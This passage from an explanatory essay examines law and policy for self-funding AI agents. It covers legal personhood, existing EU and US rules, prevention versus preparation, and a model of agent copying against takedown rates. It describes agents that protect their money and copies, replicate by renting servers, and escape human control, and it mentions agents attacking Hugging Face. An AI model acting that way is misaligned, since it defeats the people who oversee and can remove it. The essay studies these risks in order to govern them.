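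That answers the objection in principle, but limited legal personality would do little about the agents that cause the most concern. A court cannot seize a wallet without its key. It could order a stablecoin issuer to freeze the tokens, but courts can already do that without treating the agent as a person. A bond would be more useful, provided somebody refused to serve agents that had not posted one. In practice, cloud companies would again have to do this.

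Lawmakers have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, and in 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea. The EU did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI legal personhood. A foundation like Truth Terminal's is a simpler solution for agents whose makers are willing to be identified, because a foundation can own property and be sued.

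Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents acting together should count as one responsible entity, because blaming a single member often makes no sense. American courts have already done something similar with people. The founders of a cryptocurrency trading service handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), apparently hoping that regulators would have nobody to act against. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, sued the group, Ooki DAO, and delivered the court papers through its online help chat. Nobody defended it in court, and in June 2023 a judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and stop operating. The court was able to treat voting token holders as an association, but it would be harder to decide which agents belonged to a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, where some only read the message board.

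### Rules that already apply

Several of the main current rules bind the people and companies that self-funding agents depend on, though lawmakers didn't write the rules with such agents in mind.

| Rule | Who must do what | Binding? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks; high-risk systems need human oversight | Yes, but most high-risk duties do not apply yet | An agent that sells odd jobs is usually not high-risk |
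| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers and importers pay for harm from defective products, including software | Yes, through national law, for products sold from 9 December 2026 | Excludes open-source software developed outside a business |
| EU rules on crypto-assets and transfers | Exchanges and similar companies need a licence and must identify the parties to a transfer | Yes | Direct payments between private wallets |
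| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Investment firms must be able to cancel all their programs' open orders immediately | Yes | Many crypto tokens fall outside them |
| US Bank Secrecy Act | Exchanges and other money transmitters must check customers and report suspicious activity | Yes | People who spend their own money from their own wallets |
| US GENIUS Act | Stablecoin issuers must be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order | Yes, from January 2027 at the latest | Tokens without an issuer, such as ether |
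| SEC market access rule | Brokers must check orders against risk limits before they reach an exchange | Yes | Trading without a broker |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes, since January 2026 | Says nothing about agents' wallets |
| California's AI defence law (AB 316) | Defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Yes, since January 2026 | Somebody still has to find the defendant |

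There is also guidance without legal force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess, but signing it is voluntary. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed AI agents in its 2026 annual report without creating new duties.

The binding rules all apply to people or companies, not to agents. They therefore cover Truth Terminal, iLands and OpenAI's agents reasonably well, since each has an identifiable organisation behind it. They would cover an ownerless agent only when it dealt with a regulated business. The rules are weakest for computing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but two years later it had not adopted the rule. An agent might therefore face stricter checks when exchanging its earnings for dollars than when renting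 servers to run more copies of itself.

### Preventing release or preparing for it

Ball thinks all of this will come too late to prevent self-sovereign agents. Companies want agents that can work for long periods and obtain what they need, and the same abilities would let an agent support itself. Losing its money or its copies would interfere with almost any long-term goal, so an agent would have reason to protect them even if it weren't conscious and didn't want to live. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, might prevent this at one company, but nobody can impose it on every company. Ball also says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who plan to release such agents as performance art or because they don't believe mere computation can be dangerous.

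He concludes that banning open-weight models would not solve the problem, and that people might want more of them for their own defence. He compares self-sovereign agents to a new species entering an ecosystem, and thinks people will have to both fight and coexist with them. Laws could affect whether honest work is more rewarding for an agent than crime.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, puts more emphasis on prevention in his report *Sovereign Agents*. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, he wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models, and he wants people who build or deploy such agents to be legally liable for the harm they cause. He also recommends stronger identity checks, cybersecurity and payment controls. He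 considers this urgent because the loss of control could be irreversible if agents built computing infrastructure that was spread out and hard to trace. But Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* quotes the report as saying that the United States must also prepare for prevention to fail, so he and Ball disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

The benefit of preventing releases depends on how quickly people remove agents. In the worked example without deposits or identity checks, the agents copy themselves at 10% a day. If people remove 15% a day and developers release ten new agents daily, the population settles at 200. Cutting releases to five a day reduces it to 100. If people remove only 5% a day, the population grows even without new releases, and halving an initial release of 100 agents delays that growth by about 14 days. Ball's claim that somebody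 will eventually release such agents is a strong argument against relying on prevention alone. Even if the claim is right, prevention still helps where removals outpace copying, because each prevented release leaves fewer agents to remove.

A delay can also help if people use it to raise the takedown rate. This is the best argument for restricting open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. The restrictions would need international support, and there are some signs of it. CNAS's *Featured Reports* mentions that Beijing announced draft export controls in late 2026 that could mark a retreat from its support for open-weight models.

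Restrictions have political drawbacks as well as economic ones. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take more control of advanced AI. He warns that if people trust this process blindly, power over the technology could end up with intelligence agencies and political appointees. Researchers and small companies would also lose models they can study and run without permission, including for defence.

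Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that people can do terrible damage with them. It argues that the necessary interventions are usually more readily available and less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics claim. Several of the measures above fit that description. For example, checking who opens 500 accounts would catch human fraudsters as well as agents, so a cloud company has a reason to start before anyone knows whether Ball is right.
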